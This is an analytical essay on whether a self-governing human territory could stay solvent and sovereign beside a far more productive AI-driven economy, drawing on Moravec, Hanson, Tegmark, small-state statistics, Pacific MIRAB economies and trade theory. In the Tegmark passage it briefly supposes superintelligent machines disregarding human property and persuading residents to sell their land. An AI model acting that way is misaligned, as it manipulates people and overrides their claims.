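# The economics of a self-governing human territory beside a far more productive digital economy

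## The question and the evidence available

A self-governing human territory would be a bounded area with its own land, resources and law, beside a digital economy in which machines do nearly all the producing. No such territory exists yet. The producers in the digital economy might be AI systems owned by people or companies, or digital minds, meaning software with experiences and interests of its own. In either case, food, machinery, medicines and advice would cost far less to make outside the territory than inside it.

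Residents of the territory would presumably go on farming, building, teaching and nursing at human speed and cost. They would also want things they could not make, or could make only badly, such as advanced drugs or computer chips, and would need something to trade for them. A poor region today usually offers cheap labour. That is a weak offer when a machine does an hour of bookkeeping for a few cents, because a person could not buy enough food on a matching wage. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is worse at everything can gain by trading what it is least bad at, but this does not guarantee that an hour of human work buys a day's food.

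The designer of such a territory has to find out whether it could pay its way and, separately, whether it could keep making its own decisions.

### Solvency and practical sovereignty

A territory is solvent if it can pay for imports and public spending indefinitely without running out of assets or credit. It has practical sovereignty if it can make and keep decisions that its neighbour or a creditor dislikes. A government can be legally sovereign, with a seat at the United Nations, and still lack practical sovereignty because it drops any law its main funder opposes.

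Suppose a territory of one million people spends $10 billion a year on imports, or $10,000 per resident, including what its government buys abroad. A data centre operator leases a strip of its desert for $10 billion a year and may leave at ninety days' notice. The operator stays for decades, so the rent covers the imports every year. Then the assembly bans outside firms from recruiting teenagers, the operator gives notice, and the assembly repeals the ban within a week. The territory is solvent but has very little practical sovereignty.

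Suppose instead that the same territory earns $7 billion a year from hundreds of unconnected buyers and takes the missing $3 billion from a reserve of $30 billion, which earns no more than inflation. The assembly passes the same ban, and nobody outside can punish it. The ban stands, and the reserve runs out after ten years.

A territory that is insolvent in this way eventually loses its sovereignty too, because whoever lends it the $3 billion for the eleventh year can attach conditions. Losing sovereignty has a weaker effect on solvency, because a client territory can balance its books indefinitely. Independence may also reduce a territory's income. If ten smaller tenants would pay only $8 billion between them for the desert, the territory gives up $2 billion a year for the freedom to act against any one tenant's wishes.

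### Rent

If residents cannot live on wages, much of their income will have to come from rent. In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce that cannot be reproduced, such as land or a legal privilege. Usually only part of a tenant's monthly payment is rent in this sense. If a firm pays $1,000 a month for a warehouse, and building and maintaining an identical one on free land would cost $600 a month, the other $400 is rent for the site. Competition among builders cannot eliminate that $400 because they cannot make another site.

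Cheap machine production threatens most other kinds of income. A bakery's high profits attract a second bakery, and if robots can build one in a day, the profits do not last. A rare skill earns a premium until someone copies it, which takes seconds for software. A harbour, a river or a lithium deposit is harder to copy. But scarcity alone does not produce income. A harbour earns rent only if somebody wants to land goods there, and an exclusive permit earns rent only while somebody enforces it.

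### Where the idea comes from

The idea of people living on property and transfers after machines take over production is more than three decades old. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) argued that people who sell services to one another can buy food and manufactured goods only because farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on services. If robots replace those workers, the service sellers lose that income, because robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, which Moravec himself called ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with essentials that no one can afford.

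Ownership saves the situation, because shareholders go on collecting dividends and hiring other people after the workers have gone. Moravec expected everybody else to vote themselves a share. Governments would tax the robot industries and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth, until the world arrived at "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

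But Moravec's pensioners have an advantage that the territory lacks. They write the law for the robot companies, which have no vote, and they can fine a company, dissolve it or alter its software. The territory's assembly could do that only to firms inside its border, and firms can leave. Moravec warned that communities that tax too heavily run this risk.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) puts humans in a weaker position. His machines are "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers and can be copied. Competition among copies pushes wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running the hardware, and humans can no longer earn a living by working, so they live on what they own. Hanson's abstract for the chapter on humans lists real estate, stocks, bonds and patents, which people hold because they originally owned everything from which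 the em economy grew.

Hanson expected the human share of wealth to fall while total human wealth rose fast. His em economy doubles every few weeks. If it doubled once a month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and if the human share fell from all of it to 1 percent in that time, humans would still be about forty times richer than before. That is true of humans as a group, but a person who owned nothing except the ability to work would be destitute, which is why Hanson advised people to diversify out of wages. In an interview with MIT IDE, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he expected ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". He also thought the whole em era might last only a year or two, whereas a self-governing human territory is supposed to stay solvent indefinitely.

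Hanson uses an analogy with retirees to explain why ems would not simply take everything. Workers today seldom rob retirees, partly because doing so would weaken the legal and financial system that workers also rely on, and partly because of social ties. Hanson therefore recommended mixing human and em institutions. A self-governing territory deliberately separates them and so gives up some of this protection, though how much is hard to say. Shares that it holds on the same exchanges as everyone else may be fairly safe, but land under a separate legal system may not be.

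*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), comes closest to describing the territory itself. In one scenario, the Earth is divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines of human-level intelligence or above. They exist because groups of humans banded together early on and forbade the sale of property to non-humans. Residents have nothing to sell that the machines need, but Tegmark thought this did not matter because the two economies barely interact. Residents occasionally adopt outside technology that they can understand and reproduce themselves. This is enough for a territory that is content with what it can make and does not need to import, for example, a cancer drug.

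In Tegmark's mixed zones, humans earn economic rent from land, the only thing they own that the machines want to buy. Its price rises enormously, and most landowners sell a small part of their land in return for a basic income for themselves and their descendants in perpetuity. But Tegmark saw no clear reason for superintelligent machines to respect the property of people from whom they need nothing. Even machines that did respect it could persuade residents to campaign for land sales, and he thought that committed opponents of technology might sell to save a sick child.

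In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked, as an ethical question, how humans and digital minds should divide resources. They compared giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total welfare loses almost nothing under the 99.99/0.01 split. They estimated that ordinary humans could get 90 percent or more of the value they would place on having everything, because digital minds make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01 percent of it would equal the whole of today's economy.

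A percentage of the total grows whenever the economy grows, whereas a fixed piece of land gains value only if outsiders want more of what it holds. Treating the 0.01 percent as an area of land therefore changes the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that describing the split would be easier than maintaining it once digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it protects. One approach they suggested is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the split.

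In every version, humans live on claims that somebody has to enforce, and the writers disagree about what would secure that enforcement. Moravec relied on human voters, and Hanson on a common interest in stable law. Tegmark supposed an agreement among the AIs, while Shulman and Bostrom would design the digital minds to favour the arrangement. None of them drew up accounts for a bounded territory, so their work supplies assumptions to test, but the figures have to come from elsewhere.

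### How far automation has gone

The economy in these scenarios does not exist yet, though parts of it are developing quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent over what it would otherwise have been. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, in a model that omits rapid advances in robotics. The paper finds muted effects on the labour market so far, which fits either the mildest path or the very beginning of a more extreme one. There are some early signs of change in hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found that job postings grew 2.11 percent less over six months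 for each standard deviation of a firm's exposure to AI agents. Tests of paid work show faster change. The Remote Labor Index, which covers only work that a person can do at a screen, measures how many real freelance projects AI agents complete to the standard of a commissioned professional. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them when the index came out in late 2025, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for a successor.

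### What the human precedents can show

Most of the real evidence on how such a territory might work comes from the long history of small self-governing places beside richer or stronger neighbours. This evidence is limited because the neighbours in all these cases were also human.

Human economies have needed workers from neighbouring territories. For decades Lesotho, which is surrounded by South Africa, paid for many of its imports with wages its men earned in South African mines. A digital economy would have no such jobs. In the MIT IDE interview, Hanson compared human workers to horses after the arrival of cars.

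Productivity gaps were also limited. Output per person on the richer side of a land border is seldom more than a few tens of times that on the poorer side. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every month while the other stands still, the gap reaches 32 to one in five months and keeps growing. Findings about wages, land prices or bargaining at smaller gaps may not apply to larger ones.

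In past cases, people who left could also join the richer society. A young person who moves from a Native American reservation to Phoenix can take a job, send money home and perhaps return with savings. Someone who left the territory for the digital economy would find no employer, though they might get excellent medical care, and a stipend if the rules there provided one. Past emigration rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people would leave, because they come from places where emigrants could find work.

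Microstates, which are sovereign states with very small populations such as Monaco and Liechtenstein, are one useful precedent. They show that a tiny jurisdiction can prosper partly by selling legal privileges like residence or company registration, and that a larger neighbour may tolerate this. Their customers are people and firms taxed by human governments. Whether digital firms would pay for a foreign legal address depends on laws that nobody has written yet.

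Enclaves are better evidence of how much a territory depends on its neighbour than of how often the neighbour would close the border. A closed border stops a lorry whether a person or a machine is driving it, and cutting a power line or water main stops the supply whoever controls it. But human governments deciding whether to close a border worry about voters, relatives on the other side and their reputation abroad, and the managers of a digital economy might worry about other things.

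On many Native American reservations, the US government holds legal title to land in trust for a tribe or its members and limits its sale. This provides more than a century of evidence on how restricted title affects borrowing, building and whether a community keeps its land. But it is hard to infer how the same rules would work in a territory that had chosen them, because the United States imposed the system after taking most of the land, and because federal spending and nearby jobs also affect the results.

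Separatist religious communities offer evidence on the narrower question of whether people will keep living plainly when they can see a richer life nearby. Tegmark cited the Amish as a group whose living standards are at least as good as in the past. But the Amish sell furniture and farm goods to outsiders who like such products, American courts and police protect them, and they have never had to defend a border.

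Moravec offered two precedents, Switzerland and the Gulf oil states. Switzerland fits badly, since most Swiss citizens work. The Gulf states are the closest match on income, because their citizens live largely on resource rents while foreigners do much of the labour. But foreign workers in Kuwait have no vote and little property, while the machines next to the territory would belong to the richer and stronger party, or would be that party. Kuwait recovered its oil after Iraq invaded in 1990 because a foreign coalition drove the invaders out, and it is not clear who would do the same for the territory.

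## Drawing up the territory's accounts

A territory's designer needs two sets of accounts to judge whether it is solvent. One covers every payment between residents and the outside world, and the other is the government's budget. Either can balance while the other is in deficit.

### The external balance

Outside suppliers want money that they can spend outside. A territory can get it in five ways, so that in any year:

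imports = exports + income from assets abroad + transfers + borrowing + savings run down

Every item on the right is net. Income from assets abroad is what residents earn on those assets minus the profits outsiders earn on what they own inside the territory. Transfers are gifts received, such as foreign aid or money from relatives, minus gifts sent out. Selling a company to an outsider counts as borrowing, because the buyer collects its future profits.

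The two sides of the accounts are equal even when the territory is going broke. When savings run out and nobody will lend, residents have to import less, including essentials such as insulin. A designer therefore has to look at which items cover the territory's payments. Exports, investment income and transfers can continue for as long as the buyers, assets and donors remain. Borrowing and drawing down savings can't continue indefinitely, and borrowing $1 billion at 5 percent adds $50 million in interest to the next year's payments.

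A territory runs a current account deficit when it pays more abroad for imports, income and ordinary transfers than it receives. Tonga's deficit grew from 3.8 to 5.2 percent of GDP in the 2025 financial year, when the country was importing materials for reconstruction. Grants for capital projects covered it, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review reported by the local news outlet Matangi Tonga. Such a deficit does little harm while the grants continue.

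### The example territory

The calculations from here on use an invented territory of one million people, separate from the two $10 billion cases above. It imports $6 billion a year, or $6,000 per resident.

| Imports | $ billion a year | Paid for by | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and materials | 2 | Exports | 2 |
| Manufactured goods | 2 | Land leases | 1 |
| Digital and medical services | 2 | Withdrawals from the fund | 3 |
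| Total | 6 | Total | 6 |

The table leaves out most of what residents do, such as growing food, building houses and looking after one another, because no outsider pays or gets paid for it. Two territories with identical external accounts could therefore have very different standards of living.

Lease payments are much like exports, since outsiders pay to use something in the territory. How to classify the $3 billion from the fund depends on what the fund earns. If it earns $3 billion a year after inflation, the whole payment is income and can continue indefinitely. If it earns only $2 billion, the other $1 billion comes out of principal, and the territory is slowly becoming insolvent even though the table looks the same. The accounts should therefore always show payments from earnings and payments from principal on separate lines.

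### The public budget

The government's budget compares taxes, fees and other public revenue with spending on things like schools, roads and clinics. It overlaps with the external accounts because the fund belongs to the territory collectively, so its $3 billion reaches the treasury first. But the government doesn't have to buy many imports itself. It may pay teachers, who then buy imported medicines.

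A standard identity connects the two balances:

current account = (private saving − private investment) + (public revenue − public spending)

Suppose the private and public balances both start at zero, and then outside buyers lose interest and exports fall from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. The government mainly taxes houses, so its revenue holds up and its budget still balances. Residents keep importing $6 billion and cover the missing $500 million from their own accounts abroad. The private balance is now −$500 million and the public balance is still zero, so the territory has a current account deficit of $500 million that doesn't appear in the government's budget.

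The opposite case is less dangerous. The government borrows $500 million from residents to hire nurses, and the residents cut their own spending by the same amount to buy the bonds. The budget is in deficit, but private saving offsets it, so imports need not rise.

A government therefore cannot fix every shortage by raising taxes. Higher taxes can close a budget gap, but the firm that sells the territory its turbines wants to be paid in outside money, and a tax on residents brings in more of it only if they respond by importing less or selling more abroad.

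Real small states show the same mismatch. According to the World Bank's *Small States* (2023), their typical budget deficit in the decade before the pandemic was 2.1 percent of GDP, smaller than the 2.8 percent in other developing economies. But their median current account deficit was larger, at 5.4 percent of GDP compared with 3.5 percent. They financed it mostly with aid, official loans and foreign direct investment, in which outsiders buy or build businesses.

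### What statistics on small states show

Economists had good reasons to expect small states to do badly. A country of 200,000 people still needs courts and a tax office, and its home market is too small for most industries. Easterly and Kraay (2000) tested this expectation in *Small States, Small Problems?*, using 157 countries with at least ten years of comparable income figures between 1960 and 1995. Thirty-three of them had average populations below one million, from St Kitts-Nevis with 42,000 people to Mauritius with 916,000.

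Unadjusted incomes in small states covered the same range as incomes elsewhere. Easterly and Kraay used regression to compare countries on the same continent, adjusting for whether each one exported oil or belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After these adjustments, small states were about 50 percent richer than others, and nearly 40 percent richer when Bermuda and the Bahamas were excluded. Higher productivity accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage, though some of that may be due to better education, which the estimate did not separate out.

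Small states grew no faster or slower than large ones, but their annual growth was more volatile, with a standard deviation 1.4 percentage points higher. Their exports and imports together, as a share of GDP, were 54 percentage points higher. Easterly and Kraay estimated that the extra trade added about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth, while the extra volatility subtracted about 0.25.

Some of the volatility came from trade. Trade was a bigger part of small states' economies, so the same swing in export and import prices did more damage, even though their prices swung no more than other countries' did. The territory would be exposed in the same way. In the example territory, a 10 percent rise in import prices would cost $600 million a year, or 30 percent of its export earnings.

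Easterly and Kraay also found that small states' bad years did not coincide unusually often with those of rich countries, so they saw some promise in holding assets abroad as insurance. This supports having a fund, but the case is weaker for a territory whose investments, tenants and customers all depend on the same digital economy.

The record since 2000 is worse. GDP per head in developing small states has grown 2.6 percentage points a year more slowly than in other developing economies, according to the World Bank's *Fiscal Challenges in Small States* (2024). Their governments spent 39 percent of GDP between 2011 and 2019, compared with 27 percent elsewhere, partly because a small population bears the fixed costs of a state. When tourism stopped in 2020, their output fell by more than 11 percent, about seven times the fall in other developing economies. The growth gap has not closed since.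 The Commonwealth's *Global Economic Developments* forecasts growth of 2.8 percent for small island developing states in both 2026 and 2027, while developing economies as a whole are growing at around 4 percent.

These findings contradict Easterly and Kraay less than they seem to. The World Bank's sample leaves out small states that count as advanced economies, while Easterly and Kraay's included Luxembourg and Iceland. The World Bank's growth average also gives more weight to larger economies, so a slump in a few energy exporters pulls it down. A group of countries can also be richer than its neighbours while growing more slowly. The safest conclusion for the territory is that small size has not prevented prosperity, though small places need larger reserves than large ones.

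### Living on migrants and aid

Bertram and Watters (1985), in *The MIRAB Economy in South Pacific Microstates*, explained how the Cook Islands, Niue, Tokelau, Kiribati and Tuvalu paid for their imports with very little to sell. Their acronym stands for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Relatives who had moved abroad sent money home, and foreign governments paid for a civil service that employed a large share of the people who stayed.

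About 6 percent of people born in the Cook Islands lived in New Zealand in 1951, and 44 percent did by 1981. Bertram and Watters called these families "transnational corporations of kin" because they placed members wherever work paid best and moved the income around. Government provided about half of all paid jobs in the Cook Islands and over 90 percent in Tokelau.

In 1980–83, the Cook Islands imported goods worth an average of NZ$27.3 million a year in 1982 prices. Exports of goods covered 19 percent of that, tourism and sales of postage stamps to collectors 31 percent, aid 38 percent and remittances 15 percent, which left a small surplus. About half the money came from sales and half from aid and remittances. In the example territory, exports and leases similarly cover half of imports, and the fund covers the rest.

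Bertram and Watters classed aid and remittances as rent, since islanders received them for who and where they were, not for anything they produced. Rent of this kind tends to crowd out exports, an effect economists call Dutch disease. If a government office pays better than a coconut plantation, families take the office job, and the plantation decays. The example territory could face the same problem, because $3 billion a year from a fund would raise local wages and costs for exporters.

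Paying for new export industries did not reliably work. The United States gave $2.1 billion between 1987 and 2003 to the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, which together had about 160,000 people, and one result was empty fish-processing and clothing plants. But when France's transfers to French Polynesia fell, exports of black pearls rose sharply. Both cases come from *Introduction* (Bertram, 2006), a survey of research on the model.

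The geographer Harold Brookfield suggested MIRAGE as a better name because he doubted such economies could last. Bertram and Watters expected the aid to continue, since the former colonial powers felt obliged to pay and feared rival donors would replace them. They also pointed out that most of the aid came as grants, which leave no debt. They have been largely right so far, although Devpolicy's *Mired in MIRAB* (2020) lists the Cook Islands, Fiji and Palau among the countries that have become less dependent.

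Tuvalu still lives this way, though it also has fees from foreign fishing fleets and a large trust fund. Its government spent 118 percent of GDP in 2024, which was possible only because so much of its money comes from outside. According to the IMF (2025), fishing licences brought in 45 percent of GDP that year and grants another 28 percent. Both had been much higher in 2023, and the budget went from a surplus of 15 percent of GDP that year to a deficit of 8 percent in 2024.

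A fund that is large relative to a small economy can still be too small for the spending that depends on it. Tuvalu's trust fund is worth nearly three times the country's GDP, and public debt is only about 7 percent of GDP. Even so, the IMF's *Tuvalu* (2025), a statement by visiting staff, rated the country at high risk of debt distress and projected that withdrawals from its funds would not cover its future deficits.

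Other researchers have proposed alternatives to MIRAB for islands it does not fit. Godfrey Baldacchino's PROFIT model covers places such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, which make money from their power to write laws on tax, residence, shipping and finance. Jerome McElroy's SITE (small island tourist economy) model covers places like Aruba. Bernard Poirine's ARAB model replaces migration and remittances with "atomic rent", the payments that came with nuclear testing in French Polynesia.

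Bertram sorted 50 islands into the first three types and found 22 MIRAB economies and 14 PROFIT economies, with tourism overlapping both. Only French Polynesia appears on both the MIRAB and PROFIT lists. He treated all three types as temporary arrangements that a shock could end. Critics said that MIRAB describes some islands well but predicts little about their future, and he accepted this as a fair challenge.

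The territory could not copy MIRAB unchanged, because its emigrants would have no outside employers and so no wages to send home. Aid is possible, but former colonial powers paid it out of obligation and rivalry, and the managers of a digital economy may feel neither. The fund therefore has to provide the income that remittances and aid provide in the Pacific. The territory has the advantage of owning the fund, whereas Tuvalu cannot be sure of its grants from year to year.

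### The missing failures

In 2024, the World Bank classed 39 of the 66 economies with populations below 1.5 million as high-income and none as low-income, according to *Sovereignty, non-sovereignty, and economic development in small island economies* (Bertram, 2026). Someone planning a new territory might conclude that it would have a better than even chance of becoming rich.

But the count includes only places that still exist as separate economies. Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion of fewer than 300,000 people when it gave up its parliament in 1934 because it could not pay its debts. It later became a Canadian province, so it appears in no modern table of small states. Suppose that a hundred small territories were founded in 1900, that forty went broke and joined their neighbours, and that forty-five of the remaining sixty are rich today. A table of the survivors would show that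 three in four are rich, but a territory founded in 1900 had only a 45 in 100 chance of surviving and becoming rich.

Nobody has a full list of the failures, so the size of this bias is unknown. Some other gaps could have the opposite effect. A territory that prospers may attract enough immigrants to outgrow the category. Easterly and Kraay had income figures for only 33 of the 55 states and territories with fewer than a million people, and those they had to leave out included rich Liechtenstein as well as Equatorial Guinea, which was then poor.

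Selection bias has already misled researchers about whether sovereignty makes small places poorer, a question that matters to the territory. Islands that stayed attached to a larger country are richer on average than independent ones. In 2006 Bertram took this as support for the view that independence led to relative poverty by loosening the ties that brought in aid and jobs.

Bertram now considers his earlier argument refuted, because longer records show that the income gap between attached and independent islands came before the choice of status. In 1960, before most of the independent islands became independent, the attached ones already had at least twice the income per head of the others. Using imports as a stand-in for income and giving larger islands more weight, Bertram found the two groups roughly level in 1900, with the gap opening in the 1920s and 1930s. Richer colonies may have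 been better able to bargain for continued ties, or the colonial powers may have kept the valuable ones.

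## Deciding whether to trade or be self-sufficient

The example territory spends $6 billion a year on imports. It could avoid this expense by choosing autarky, which means living only on what it produces at home. Whether that is sensible depends on how much residents gain from trading with a neighbour that is better at making everything, and on whether they could return to self-sufficiency if trade became unfavourable.

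### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose that machines outside the territory take one hour to produce either a tonne of grain or a device, such as a tablet computer or an insulin pump. Inside, a tonne of grain takes 20 hours of human labour and a device takes 2,000. The machines are faster at both, but a resident who builds a device gives up the 100 tonnes of grain they could have grown in that time, while the outside producer gives up only one tonne. The territory therefore has a comparative advantage in grain, because it gives up fewer devices for each tonne of grain than the outside economy does.

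If the two sides swap two tonnes of grain for one device, residents get the device for 40 hours of work instead of 2,000. The outside producer gains too, because it spends one machine-hour making the device and receives grain that would have taken it two machine-hours to produce. Any price between one and 100 tonnes per device leaves both sides better off than no trade.

If many outside firms compete to sell devices, the price should fall close to one tonne, which is what a device costs them. The territory is too small for its orders to push the price up. A single seller could charge nearly 100 tonnes, and residents would then work almost as long for a device as if they had built it themselves.

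Even at the best possible price, an hour of farm work buys only what a machine makes in three minutes. If a machine-hour costs a dollar, the hour of farm work earns five cents. That matters a great deal to anyone who has to live on those earnings, but it doesn't hurt residents who eat their own grain, because an hour in the field still yields 50 kilograms of it.

The neighbour's gain is also tiny. If the territory sold a million tonnes of grain a year at two tonnes per device, the digital economy would save 500,000 machine-hours, or $500,000. Inspecting the grain and enforcing the contracts could easily cost more than that, in which case nobody outside would buy. In Paul Krugman's standard 1979 model, countries trade to gain larger scale and more varieties of goods. *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2025) shows that the more productive country in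 this model does better in autarky if its partner's productivity is low enough, even when trade costs nothing to arrange.

### The gains-from-trade theorem

The general result behind the grain example dates back at least to Samuelson (1939), who argued in *The Gains from International Trade* that some trade is better for a country than none, but conceded that nobody could show free trade to be the best kind. Samuelson and Murray Kemp each returned to the problem in 1962. In its usual form, the theorem is that a country able to trade can make every resident at least as well off as under self-sufficiency if the winners compensate the losers.

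The proof is short. Suppose residents have 10,000 hours of labour and, without trade, use 6,000 to grow 300 tonnes of grain and 4,000 to build two devices. When trade opens, they can still do exactly that, so their options have not shrunk. But they can also put all 10,000 hours into grain, harvest 500 tonnes, eat 300 as before and swap the other 200 for 100 devices. In general, if p stands for the prices at which the country trades, y₀ for what it produced in autarky and y₁ for the output that earns the most at those prices, then

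p·y₁ ≥ p·y₀

Without trade, people consume what they produce, so y₀ is also what they used to consume. Their income from trade is therefore always enough to buy those same goods, usually with something left over.

The theorem compares trade with being left alone, so it assumes that residents securely own their land and labour and can refuse any offer. If the digital economy can take their land, residents who refuse to trade may not be able to remain self-sufficient.

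Compensation is harder to arrange than the theorem makes it look. Before trade, a device exchanged for 100 tonnes of grain inside the territory, and an hour of device-making earned 50 kilograms, the same as an hour of farming. After trade, a device exchanges for two tonnes, and an hour of device-making earns one kilogram. Device-makers who own fields can farm them, but the others may be ruined even though the territory now has fifty times as many devices.

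According to *The gains from trade and refusal to trade*, Kemp himself observed that the theorems are "true but irrelevant" unless a government makes lump-sum transfers, meaning payments that do not depend on how people respond to them. Glick and Lozada (2025) criticize the standard case for free trade on these grounds, since it counts a gain whenever the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The territory is better placed than most countries to avoid this problem because it can write the compensation into law before it opens to trade.

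### When the neighbour gets better at what the territory sells

A faster-growing neighbour sometimes benefits a country and sometimes does it serious harm. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, worked out when each happens. His model has an America with 100 workers and a China with 1,000, and both countries spend half their income on each of two goods. American workers are ten times as productive on average, but their lead is larger in good 1 than in good 2. Moving from self-sufficiency to free trade raises each American's real income from 0.5 to 1.0 on Samuelson's index.

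He then let China improve in two ways. When China's productivity in its export, good 2, quadrupled, American income doubled to 2.0 because imports became cheaper. When China instead became sixteen times better at good 1, which America had been exporting, the two countries ended up with the same relative costs. Neither had any reason to trade, and American income fell from 1.0 to 0.5, its autarky level. Samuelson stressed that the loss was permanent, though he called the example overdramatic. In a milder version with three goods, trade increased and America still lost 20.6 percent of its income, but it remained about a quarter better off than in autarky.

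The territory faces the same risk. If outside machines learned to grow a tonne of grain in a hundredth of a machine-hour, the outside producer would give up 100 tonnes of grain for each device it made, the same as the territory does. A device that the territory can now get for 40 hours of work would again take 2,000 hours, even though nothing had changed inside the border.

Oddly, further progress in growing grain outside would help the territory. If a tonne took only a thousandth of a machine-hour to grow there, a device would cost 1,000 tonnes outside, and the territory would gain a comparative advantage in devices. It could then build a device in 2,000 hours and, at a price of 500 tonnes, trade it for grain at four hours a tonne instead of 20. But it could switch only if somebody still knew how to build a device.

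In all these cases, autarky is the floor. Samuelson's Americans cannot fall below 0.5 because he assumed that their own technology does not change.

### What autarky has cost

Governments almost never stop trading altogether, so the evidence on how low that floor is comes from a few unusual episodes.

In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports to try to make Britain stop seizing American ships and sailors. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home and their prices fell by about 27 percent, while imported goods became about a third more expensive.

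Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used these prices to estimate the embargo's damage. At embargo prices, the imports of 1807 were worth $46.9 million more than the exports that had paid for them. He subtracted $13.8 million, mainly to account for tariffs still collected and people switching to other products, which left a loss of $33 million. That was 4.9 percent of national income (range 4.2 to 5.5 percent), at a time when exports and shipping earned about 13 percent. His 2001 working paper had put the loss at 8 percent. Nearly half of imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily replace, and the fourteen-month embargo was too short for them to build much new industry.

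Political support for the embargo failed before the economy did. The House of Representatives voted 82 to 45 for the embargo in 1807 and 82 to 33 against keeping it in 1809, and the number of New England members supporting it fell from nineteen to one.

Japan provides the same experiment in reverse, since it opened to trade in 1859 after more than 200 years of near-total isolation. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, valued Japan's imports and exports after opening at the prices of the early 1850s. They concluded that trade would have raised income by at most 8 or 9 percent of GDP. By their figures, woollen cloth and muskets account for nearly two-thirds of the gain, because Japan had no sheep and its gunsmiths had fallen two centuries behind.

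A community that valued its independence might happily accept a loss of 5 or 9 percent to keep it. But both figures leave out what a country learns from foreigners. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Western machinery arrived in large amounts, and they thought such longer-run effects were probably much larger than those they measured.

The productivity gaps were also small by the standards of a digital economy. British factories had cut the real price of cotton cloth by about three-quarters since the 1780s, while Japanese weavers still worked much as British ones had before then, which suggests a gap of roughly four to one. In the grain example, by contrast, a home-built device takes fifty times as much labour as an imported one.

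When the gap is that wide, the measured gain from trade depends heavily on which prices are used. Bernhofen and Brown estimated how much extra income people in autarky would have needed, at autarky prices, to buy what trade would have given them. In the example with 10,000 hours of labour, output before trade is worth 500 tonnes of grain (300 tonnes plus two devices at 100 tonnes each), and the 98 extra devices gained through trade would cost 9,800 tonnes. The gain by this measure is 1,960 percent of income. At the trading economy's prices, a device costs two tonnes. Income with trade is then 500 tonnes and the old autarky consumption would cost 304, so the loss from ending trade is 39 percent.

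The two methods give similar answers when price differences are small, but here one answer is fifty times the other, and neither is believable. The larger is too high because nobody would pay 100 tonnes for their hundredth device. If the devices are insulin pumps, the smaller is too low, because the people who lose them lose far more than two tonnes' worth.

A wide gap need not mean a large loss, though. Bernhofen and Brown pointed out that prices can change dramatically without much effect on welfare if people trade only small quantities. A community that wants few devices would lose little by building its own or doing without. But the example territory spends $2 billion a year on digital and medical services alone, so the historical figures are almost certainly far too low for it.

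### Whether people could live on wages

The analysis so far treats the territory as a single trader with its own land, but most of the argument about AI and comparative advantage concerns people who have only their labour to sell.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have well-paid work because AI needs computing power, which is limited, and people don't. Suppose a doctor produces $200 of value in an hour, and a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 by seeing the same patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the doctor, even though it is five times as productive at medicine. In a very rich society, the doctor might be paid very well.

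The argument depends on what limits the computing power. If adding enough for one appointment costs $50, the AI can do the engineering and see the patient too. If five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, the doctor could charge no more than $10 for each. Smith replies that a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so it gives up more and more by diverting AI to medicine. That is right only if the supply of computing power cannot keep up with demand. Otherwise, competing suppliers add capacity until its price falls to what it costs to build and run.

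Smith recognises the danger. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care that people could use more profitably for other purposes. He therefore thinks that human wages are safe only if AI faces limits that people do not, either because something other than energy limits chip production or because governments restrict the land and energy that data centres can use.

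*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of the policy argument, reports that the most alarmed camp fears AI will encroach even on work where people keep a comparative advantage. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something unless relative costs are identical, but AI can make that advantage worth very little.

That is close to the position of Matthew Barnett. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guessed that there is about a one in three chance of this happening within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His reasoning starts from a standard production function,

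Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land, and the three exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AI that can do any job counts as labour, and both it and capital can multiply, but land cannot.

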